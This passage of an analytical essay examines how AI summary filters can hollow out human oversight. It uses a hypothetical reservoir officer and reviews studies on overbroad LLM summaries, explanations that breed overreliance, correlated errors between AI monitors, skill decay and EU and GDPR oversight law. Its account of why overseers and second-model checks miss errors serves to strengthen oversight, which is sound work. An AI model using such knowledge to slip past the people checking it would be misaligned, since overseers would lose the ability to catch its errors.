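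One of the trials found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. That sentence omits the dose, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, without indicating that anything was left out.

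Peters and Chin-Yee also tried telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. They tested the newer models on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one.

| AI model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
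| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy therefore made most models less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may have triggered it, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. The experts were writing for other experts, and summaries from a university press office might have contained more broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader claims went beyond the original articles, not whether they were true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

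Newer tests measure somewhat different things. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short AI summaries of papers varied widely in length and could be harder to read than the abstracts. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that AI answers about cancer research papers captured most of the key points that three experts had made between them. An AI filter may therefore be quite good at keeping what experts would keep.

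Omissions in a paper seem to be harder to notice than flaws in what it says. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) found that AI models were best at spotting weaknesses in a paper's analysis of its results and worst at spotting them in its review of earlier work. A reader can often find a faulty analysis by reading the paper closely, but has to know the field to see that an important study is missing.

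### Explanations that reassure

An officer might hope to recognise a bad filter by the bad reasons it gives in the half page. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested a similar hope in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI model recommended an answer for each biography and was right about eight. Its six errors all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

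Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw highlighted words that had led to it. One group saw words about the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and another saw words associated with gender, such as "husband". The recommendations were the same for everyone.

Explanations did not help people find the errors. Accuracy was 59% without an explanation, 57% when the explanation showed job words and 58% when it showed gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance. Always following the AI model would have scored 57%. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words rejected the advice 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job words, but were no better at choosing which advice to reject.

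ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports that people who saw job words "often assumed the AI was free of gender bias". Schoeffer and colleagues used a slightly less specific measure, which averaged people's agreement with three statements about fairness, one of which was that the AI's procedures are free of bias. The ratings were higher with job words than with gendered ones.

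The job words were an accurate explanation, because the model did use them. But an explanation of one biography cannot show that the errors follow gender. To see that pattern, someone has to compare the model's answers for many biographies with the correct answers, and a list of sensible words gives people little reason to do so. The half page could reassure an officer in the same way, since every reason on it may be relevant and correct.

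Explanations that explicitly mention fairness may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that such explanations slightly improved people's parole decisions but did not significantly reduce their tendency to defer to the AI system. In that study, someone had already identified fairness as the issue, much as the researchers in Indonesia had identified pod size.

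Explanations can also be useful on average while making errors harder to catch. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students to choose one of five drugs in each of 15 cases. Adding an explanation to the AI advice raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The advice was right 73% of the time, so the students gained about 3 points overall. Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations that sound equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong.

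When an AI system recommends rejecting something, a convincing explanation can lead people to stop considering it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which 228 experienced evaluators screened proposals for a social innovation competition. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the advice more, especially advice to reject, and they turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have kept. Someone who reads only the remaining proposals cannot tell that this happened.

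### Explanations that people choose not to open

The authority could put the omitted material behind a button, but this would help only if officers pressed it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people often decline even a free explanation. The 2,512 participants (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*) acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans, and an AI system predicted which borrowers would default. About 80% chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Explanations on Mute*).

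People whose bonus depended on repayment avoided explanations more than others did, particularly when they knew that an explanation might involve race or gender. That difference almost disappeared when Chan removed the demographic information. Some of them apparently did not want to learn that a profitable recommendation was discriminatory. An officer who would have to report a leaking wall and deal with the consequences might have a similar reason not to look.

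In a second experiment, participants made a reasoning mistake unrelated to conscience. An AI system had labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, the label was unreliable. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose only when Chan walked them through the logic. An officer who knows about the silt in the lake might likewise not realize how much they would gain from learning which survey the AI system uses.

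### Asking a second AI system

A second AI system could read the same several hundred measurements and look for anything the first had wrongly dropped. Suppose each system misses 10% of the facts that belong on the half page. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. But if the second system misses half of what the first one misses, together they will miss 5%. The second system is still worth having, but it catches far less than the authority might expect.

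Different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so buying the two best systems on the market may not yield very independent answers.

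Kim and colleagues also found that a model marking other models' answers scored weaker models too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Forecasting shows the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes the figures less certain. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) worked out how many independent forecasters a group of copies of one model is worth. For N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the number is

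N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.679, this comes to about 1.4. The ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such comparisons depend on how much agreement one expects. Two models may fail together because some questions are hard, and agreement that looks excessive under one assumption can look ordinary under another. The objection matters for deciding whether AI companies are building systems that are too similar, but it matters less to the authority. If an obscure notice is hard for every system to classify, the second system will probably miss it too, whatever the reason.

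These tests mostly concern wrong answers rather than omissions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* comes closer to testing for omissions because it asked for each paper's limitations. The AI models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones. A second expert would therefore have added more to the list than a second AI model.

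A second system also needs the original measurements, not just the half page. If the authority asks it only what the officer needs to know about the gates, it can be completely independent, make no mistakes, and still leave out the seepage.

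## What happens to background knowledge under repeated AI help

The authority can ask a second AI system to look for seepage only if somebody there thinks of it. An officer who worked the gates before the half page existed might well think of it, because he or she went through the measurements every evening for years. After ten years of reading half pages, that officer may have forgotten what normal seepage looks like, and newer colleagues will never have known.

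### An illustrative model

A toy model with invented numbers shows how this could happen too slowly for anyone to notice. Let K be an officer's background knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level that constant unaided work can maintain. Each year a tenth of it fades. Practice restores up to 0.1, in proportion to s, the share of cases the officer works through without AI help:

K next year = 0.9 × K this year + 0.1 × s

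The knowledge of an officer who works every case unaided (s = 1) stays at 1, because practice replaces what fades. If the half page then arrives and the officer works only one case in five unaided (s = 0.2), that knowledge falls towards 0.2, dropping below 0.5 in the tenth year. New officers start at 0, and those who work one case in five unaided never get above 0.2.

| Years | Experienced officer, with half page | New officer, with half page | New officer, always unaided |
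|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

The experienced officer loses only 8% in the first year, which would be hard to detect. If the authority gave up the half page after ten years, this officer would need about sixteen years of unaided work to get back to 0.9. Many officers would retire before then, leaving colleagues who had never been above 0.2.

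Research on pilots supports the idea that knowledge fades without practice. Casner and colleagues (2014), cited in Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), found that flying skills, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures, deteriorate in automated cockpits when pilots rarely practise them.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that an officer learns nothing from cases worked with AI help. Suppose an aided case teaches a fraction a of what an unaided one does. Knowledge then settles at s + a(1 − s). If a is 0.5, the experienced officer's knowledge settles at 0.6 and never drops below 0.5. If a is 1, the officer loses nothing. Experiments on AI help roughly indicate whether a is closer to 0 or to 1, although none tested anything quite like the half page.

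### Working alone after AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with a total of 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems in two trials and answered reading comprehension questions in the third. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, GPT-5 already had the solutions, so these participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI system without warning, and everyone did three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty for wrong answers.

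| Trial | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in solving are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipping in the second trial could be. The first trial probably exaggerates the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI system's answers. The second trial excluded people based on an unaided test at the start, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

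These results probably don't show fading, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI help had just practised on about a dozen problems, while many of the others had let GPT-5 solve the problems for them. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways, although they did about equally well on the opening test. The results suggest that *a* is low for people who ask for answers and may be much higher for people who ask for hints.

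Trattner argues that a test of what people retain should come after a delay, use new problems, and compare AI users with people who practised unaided. Liu and colleagues met the last two conditions but tested people immediately, so their trials don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

In an Anthropic study by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 novice software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with access to AI help. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that those with access understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the help passively. They also did not save a significant amount of time.

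Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, asked 34 computer engineering students to inspect written requirements for two video games and mark flaws such as ambiguous wording or contradictory numbers. Half used ChatGPT in the first session and worked alone in the second, a week later. The other half did the reverse. Detection scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, though the ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

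Everyone did better in the second session, but students who had started without ChatGPT improved by about 12%, compared with 6% or 7% for those who had started with it. Broccia and colleagues take this as a sign that early AI help slows learning. With only two groups and two sessions, however, a lasting effect of ChatGPT is hard to separate from its effect during the session. The students also had a list of nine types of flaw to look for, which the officer does not have.

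Some studies find no loss. Trattner describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI help improved people's decisions while they had it but had no detectable effect afterwards. This could mean that a is close to 1 for that task, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

An authority could easily mistake good work done with AI help for knowledge. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI help overestimated how well they did later without it. Once the help was gone, those who had asked for it solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but people who ask for help may be weaker at puzzles to begin with.

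### Evidence from months and years

The longest of these studies, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. It compared pupils who started using AI tools at different times with pupils who never did. Six months after pupils started, their homework scores had risen by 18%, and the average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in the two big entrance exams eventually fell by 18% and 24%, though the full drop took about two years to appear.

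If that delay is real, experiments lasting a few minutes may miss most of the harm. But nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, and a pupil who was losing interest in school might both start using it and do worse in exams. Strömberg and colleagues have to assume that, without AI, the users' results would have changed in the same way as the non-users'. The estimated drop in monthly exam scores is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations. They explain that averaging each pupil's scores across subjects makes the drop look about twice as large as it would on the more common measure.

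Most of the loss came from the 81% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and still got high marks, which suggests they were handing it over to AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams. The harm from five months of AI use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may have been adapting.

Like the new officers, these pupils were still acquiring the knowledge. The best-known evidence about experienced people comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in procedures without AI help. The rate fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced an AI system to 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the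 study covered only nineteen doctors, and two related measures did not fall significantly. The drop is consistent with fading, but a change in patients could also explain it.

Trattner also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026), in which people checked claims through conversations with an AI system. The system made them more accurate while they were using it. Their accuracy on new claims immediately afterward declined from week to week, but the study had no group without AI help to show whether this would have happened anyway.

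### What people come across while learning

People looking for one thing can learn about other things. An officer who reads the measurements to operate the gates will at least have the seepage readings in view, though many might not notice them.

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. One group used ChatGPT and the other used Google with its AI summaries turned off. Participants kept diaries of how they looked for information and took a test at the end.

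Each group started with 40 people, but only 14 in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 on the final test, against 12.9 for the Google group, a gap that could be due to chance (P = 0.069, one-sided test). The gaps were larger on two questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. On one, 57% of the ChatGPT group correctly interpreted a nutrition label, compared with 95% of the Google group. Mittal and colleagues found these larger gaps by comparing the groups on each question separately, which makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance.

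The diaries show bigger differences.

| What people described doing | ChatGPT diary entries | Google diary entries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing with no particular need in mind | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing information by how credible it was | 0% | 31% |
| Checking against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away a ready-made product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

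The second row matters most for decisions no one has posed yet, because browsing is how people find things they had no reason to look for. The last two rows roughly match the difference between knowing what to choose and knowing why. For example, one participant who asked how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain got a meal plan and the offer of a grocery list, while a Google user with a similar question found the recommended percentages on a dietitian's blog.

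The ChatGPT users also encountered a small relevance filter. One wrote that ChatGPT "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat", and the ChatGPT group did worse on a question comparing animal and plant protein. The participant presumably noticed this assumption because they already knew that many people don't eat meat. An officer would need similar knowledge about dams to notice that the half page treats the wall as sound.

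The diaries record only what people chose to write down, and the many dropouts may have behaved differently. Melumad and Yun (2025) report a similar pattern from seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who learned about a topic from an AI summary felt their knowledge was shallower than did those who learned from web links, even when the main facts were the same. They then wrote sparser and less original advice on the topic. People writing advice decide for themselves what to mention, so the task comes closer than a quiz to testing what they would bring up unprompted.

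### Admitting ignorance and asking again

Most of these studies tested people on problems the researchers had set. To raise a new question, people also have to notice that they don't know something and be willing to pursue it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the first of these in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some received advice from an AI model, and the researchers had picked details that this model nearly always got wrong. In some experiments, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

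| Experiment | Questions declined without AI advice | Questions declined with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Live advice on request, no money at stake | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded advice on request, no money at stake | 44% | 3% |
| Recorded advice on request, regular reminders of the money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, regular reminders of the money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI advice got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. In the experiment that asked about confidence, people with advice rated theirs at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without. Some people must have given up correct answers for the AI model's wrong ones. Paying for accuracy made people ask for advice less often and get more questions right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without advice.

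Like the advice about films, the half page arrives automatically and always contains an answer. But the half page is usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test good advice. Someone with a reliable adviser has less reason to say "I don't know". The experiments also measured what people did with the advice in front of them, so they don't show that AI help makes people less willing to admit ignorance later.

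Only one of these studies counted the questions people asked. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave six science problems to each of 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15, and let them ask ChatGPT as many questions as they liked. The researchers suggested an opening question for each problem, and some of these questions were deliberately vague. Pupils rated every answer and then explained the science in their own words.

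Across all six problems, the pupils asked 22 follow-up questions, about one for every 17 problems attempted, and 49 of the 63 pupils asked none. It is unlikely that they asked so few because they already understood, as Miyake and Norman's trained students did with the easy manual, since only about half of the pupils' final explanations were good. They also accepted 71% of the answers that the researchers considered vague or superficial, close to the 76% they accepted of the better answers. Even when pupils correctly judged an answer unsatisfactory, they followed it up only 32% of the time.

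Pupils who were more sceptical of AI tended to ask more follow-up questions. Pupils who felt confident about a topic beforehand were worse at telling good answers from poor ones, though confidence is not the same as knowledge.

Every pupil used ChatGPT, so the study can't show that ChatGPT reduced how many questions they asked. They might have asked a teacher just as few, and an hour for six problems left little time for more. The version of ChatGPT was also already old, and a current system would probably give fewer superficial answers.

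Repeated AI help could make people less inclined to ask questions. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (Monosov, 2026) treats asking as a choice in which people weigh quick relief from uncertainty against effort, later benefits and the value of leaving a question open. Monosov suggests that people who keep getting fast, easy answers may gradually come to prefer questions they can settle quickly. Liu and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the skipping in their trials. People may get used to tasks taking seconds, so that working alone feels harder than before. Both ideas are still hypotheses.

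In a direct test, researchers would give some officers the half page for a year while others worked without it, then count how often each group asked about something the half page never mentioned. None of the experiments here did anything like this, so the claim that AI help reduces new questions is an inference from what people know, how they search and how readily they give up.

### Using the saved effort for larger questions

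People who save effort on routine work could put it into something more important, as they have often done with earlier tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the few findings of lost skill with a large body of research on previous technologies, which mostly suggests the opposite. An officer who no longer has to read several hundred measurements has more time to think about the dam as a whole.

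The best support for this comes from a randomized experiment in which undergraduates learned a new topic with or without AI access (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*). Those with access scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The gain was still there a week later. In the toy model, a would be greater than 1 for these students, because they learned more with AI help than without it. Strömberg and colleagues also cite Kestin and colleagues (2025), who found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than in an active class.

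The AI systems may have saved people different kinds of work, which would explain why Contractor and Reyes's result seems to conflict with Mittal and colleagues'. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's study saved time on writing and used it to search. The people learning about nutrition left much of the searching and selecting to ChatGPT, and they browsed less. The half page also replaces searching and selecting, so Mittal and colleagues' study is probably the better guide to what would happen to the officer.

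How much people learn also depends on what an AI system leaves them to do. In earlier experiments on nutrition decisions, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people learned more when an AI system gave them an explanation without a recommendation, so that they had to use the explanation to reach a decision themselves. Trattner describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people did better on their own after seeing explanations that contrasted two choices than after seeing explanations of only one. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared four kinds of chatbot in a study of 85 participants. People who used a standard chatbot felt that they understood a lot but learned the least, while those who got guided hints learned the most.

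None of these studies measured whether people used the saved effort to raise larger questions. In the Chinese study, pupils saved an average of 19 minutes per assignment, and nothing in their exam results suggested that they had spent the time on harder work. They may have had little reason to, since their teachers still set the same assignments.

If the half page saves the officer an hour every evening, the officer could put 365 hours a year, or about nine working weeks, to better use, such as a summer with the maintenance crew. But that will happen only if somebody at the authority suggests it, and a manager who sees an idle hour every evening may prefer to shorten the shift.

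## How oversight can lose its substance and keep its form

An officer's knowledge can fade while the authority's rules stay the same. The officer still makes the final decision on the gates, signs the log every evening and may overrule the half page at any time. An auditor who compared today's rulebook with the one from before the half page would find that the officer has kept every power. But an officer who never thinks of the wall will never object to how the authority maintains it. In nominal oversight, the legal powers and procedures remain, but the overseer can no longer form an independent objection.

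### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have all of the following:

- *Causal power*: the person can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count.
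- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and an action that would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who badly needs sleep may not be able to.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

On their account, anyone with the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a responsible person who also has good intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

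A decision-sufficient explanation does not reduce the officer's causal power. The officer can still work the gates against the advice and phone the dam engineer on any evening. But it does narrow the officer's epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the relevant objectives, not perfect knowledge, so whether the half page is enough depends on the objective. It gives the officer enough to choose well tonight, but not enough to keep the town safe from the dam. The authority probably wrote the broader objective into the job description and checks only the narrower one.

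The officer may not feel any loss. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a crash than those who had one. The officer has a meaningful choice every evening, to release or hold, and may feel well informed because of it.

Sterz and colleagues say that some filtering helps epistemic access. They describe a hiring tool that picks out the applicants whom an AI system has obviously treated fairly, which leaves far fewer cases for a person to review. This is useful if the tool's designers knew what kinds of unfairness to look for. But if the AI system is unfair in a way they never considered, the tool may class the affected applicants as obviously treated fairly, and the reviewer will never see their cases.

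### Overload, hurry and deference

Oversight can also fail for more familiar reasons. According to Sterz and colleagues, exhaustion weakens an overseer's knowledge, self-control and intentions. Time pressure limits what the overseer can find out and, in extreme cases, what they can do, such as when the option to override lasts a split second. Automation bias, the habit of using a machine's answer instead of looking for information, is most likely with a reliable system, because the overseer then has reason to attend to other things.

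In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. More time would have helped, because they had the students' answers, the marks and a sample solution in front of them.

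More time would not help the reservoir officer in the same way. Suppose the officer is well rested, has a free morning, and has orders to distrust the half page, so overload, hurry and deference are mostly removed. The officer can check the lake level, work out the decision independently and perhaps overrule the advice, but nothing on the half page gives the officer a reason to ask about the wall.

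In practice these problems overlap, since a tired officer is also less likely to think of the wall. A manager can even replace one problem with another when officers complain that they have too much to read. The obvious remedy is a stricter filter, but the officers can't tell what it leaves out.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in critical infrastructure. The requirement does not apply yet, because an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

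The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets the official standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

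The wording in the European Commission's *Article 14* obliges providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
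- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop it safely

An officer with only the half page could probably manage the last four. Training can cover over-reliance, the half page is easy to interpret, and the officer can ignore it or switch the system off. The duty to detect malfunctions is harder to meet, because an officer who never sees the notice about scaffolding in the riverbed cannot detect that the system misfiled it. That notice, like everything else the filter drops, is part of the system's input. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list mentions a system's output but never its input, although understanding the input can matter just as much.

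The wall raises a different legal question, because rising seepage is a fault in the dam and the AI system is working as designed. Article 14 covers risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may emerge when people use the system. A lawyer for the authority could argue that the AI system did not cause the leak, and a lawyer for the town could answer that officers stopped checking the seepage readings because of the half page. Both interpretations seem possible, and the text does not clearly support one over the other.

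Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, separately restricts decisions that significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan, if they are based solely on automated processing. It therefore matters what counts as human involvement. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) set out the usual test, which Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, repeats in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider "all the relevant data".

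Suppose an AI system summarizes loan applications for a bank employee and leaves out a letter that explains two missed payments. The employee has full authority, reads the whole summary carefully and confirms the refusal. If the test requires the employee to consider the information that is in fact "relevant", the employee has failed it without knowing. If "relevant" means whatever the system classed as relevant, every filter passes automatically, which can hardly be the intention. A reviewer who sees only the summary therefore passes the test only if the system left out nothing relevant, and neither the reviewer nor an inspector reading the same summary can tell whether anything relevant is missing.

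The applicant can sometimes correct this, because they know about the letter and can send it again. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that a review of a contested automated decision should include any additional information the person provides. In the reservoir case, nobody has a similar reason to report the seepage.

### Green's criticism and two replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Green objects that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). He argues that the evidence does not support this assumption, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies avoid accountability by pointing to the human in charge. According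 to Sterz and colleagues, he proposes instead that institutions should have to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies. It found that, on average, people and AI systems together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination fell short of that baseline when the AI system outperformed the people, and exceeded it when the AI system did not. Better AI systems could therefore make human overseers less useful, at least for decisions somebody has already posed. These studies have less bearing on whether a person might notice a decision that nobody has posed.

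One reply to Green is that oversight fails when organizations leave it to a single person who watches outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers. At the reservoir, the officer would oversee each recommendation in real time. Someone else would handle systemic oversight, looking for patterns over weeks or months, and a compliance officer would enforce rules and contracts. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a stricter test than whether a human was present. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

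The officer has almost the opposite problem, with the agency to act but no reason to use it. Layers would help if someone in another layer saw different information. A systemic overseer who compared the old survey with a year of lake levels might well find the silt, but one whose monthly report consisted of thirty half pages would be no more likely than the officer to think of the wall.

Lumbroso (2026) notes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone can approve an output without understanding any of it. Lumbroso proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that an outsider can test. With the earlier costs for releasing and holding, the half page might read "hold, but release if the chance of heavy rain is above 10%". An auditor could then enter a 15% chance and see whether the advice changed.

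This might even draw attention to the wall. A complete list of conditions for "hold" would include "unless the wall has become too weak for a full lake", and that line would be true years before the wall was weak enough to matter. But a real recommendation could change for hundreds of reasons, so somebody would have to choose which to print. If a system's designers assumed that the wall can never fail, its list would not include the wall's weakness. Lumbroso's examples of the method are illustrations from the author's software projects, with no comparison group.

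### Two reviewers with nearly the same record

Green's alternative requires a way to measure whether people can oversee a system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained, but this does not establish that oversight works. The second approach is to watch overseers for a set period and see whether they catch errors, which is more convincing but takes money and expertise.

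Even the better approach can fail to detect the loss of broad understanding. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. Fifteen of the errors are of known kinds, and five are of a new kind. Two reviewers each catch 90% of the errors of known kinds. One has broad understanding and also catches 60% of the new errors, while the other catches none of them. For simplicity, neither overrides a correct decision.

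| Average result | With broad understanding | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds caught, out of 15 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| New kind caught, out of 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Cases overridden, out of 1,000 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Errors that get through | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Score on a test with 20 planted errors of known kinds | 18 | 18 |

The second reviewer lets through nearly twice as many errors, yet the two score the same on the test. Their override counts differ by only three in a thousand cases. If they review different cases, chance variation in the number of errors each one meets will typically make those counts differ by about 5.5. Each would need to review some 13,000 cases before the expected gap was twice the typical chance difference.

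Giving both reviewers the same cases would make the three extra overrides stand out, but someone would still have to judge whether they were justified. An auditor familiar only with the known kinds of error might mark all three as false alarms and conclude that the reviewer with broad understanding was less accurate.

The two reviewers could also be the same person ten years apart. Overrides would fall from 16.5 to 13.5 per thousand as that person's background knowledge faded. Managers would expect the same fall if the AI system had improved, and would probably prefer that explanation.

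A better test would plant errors of the new kind. With just five, the reviewer with broad understanding would catch at least one 99% of the time, and the other reviewer would catch none. But the examiner has to think of the new kind of error first, and an outsider with access to the organization may be more likely to do so than a colleague who reads the same summaries.

### The link to gradual disempowerment

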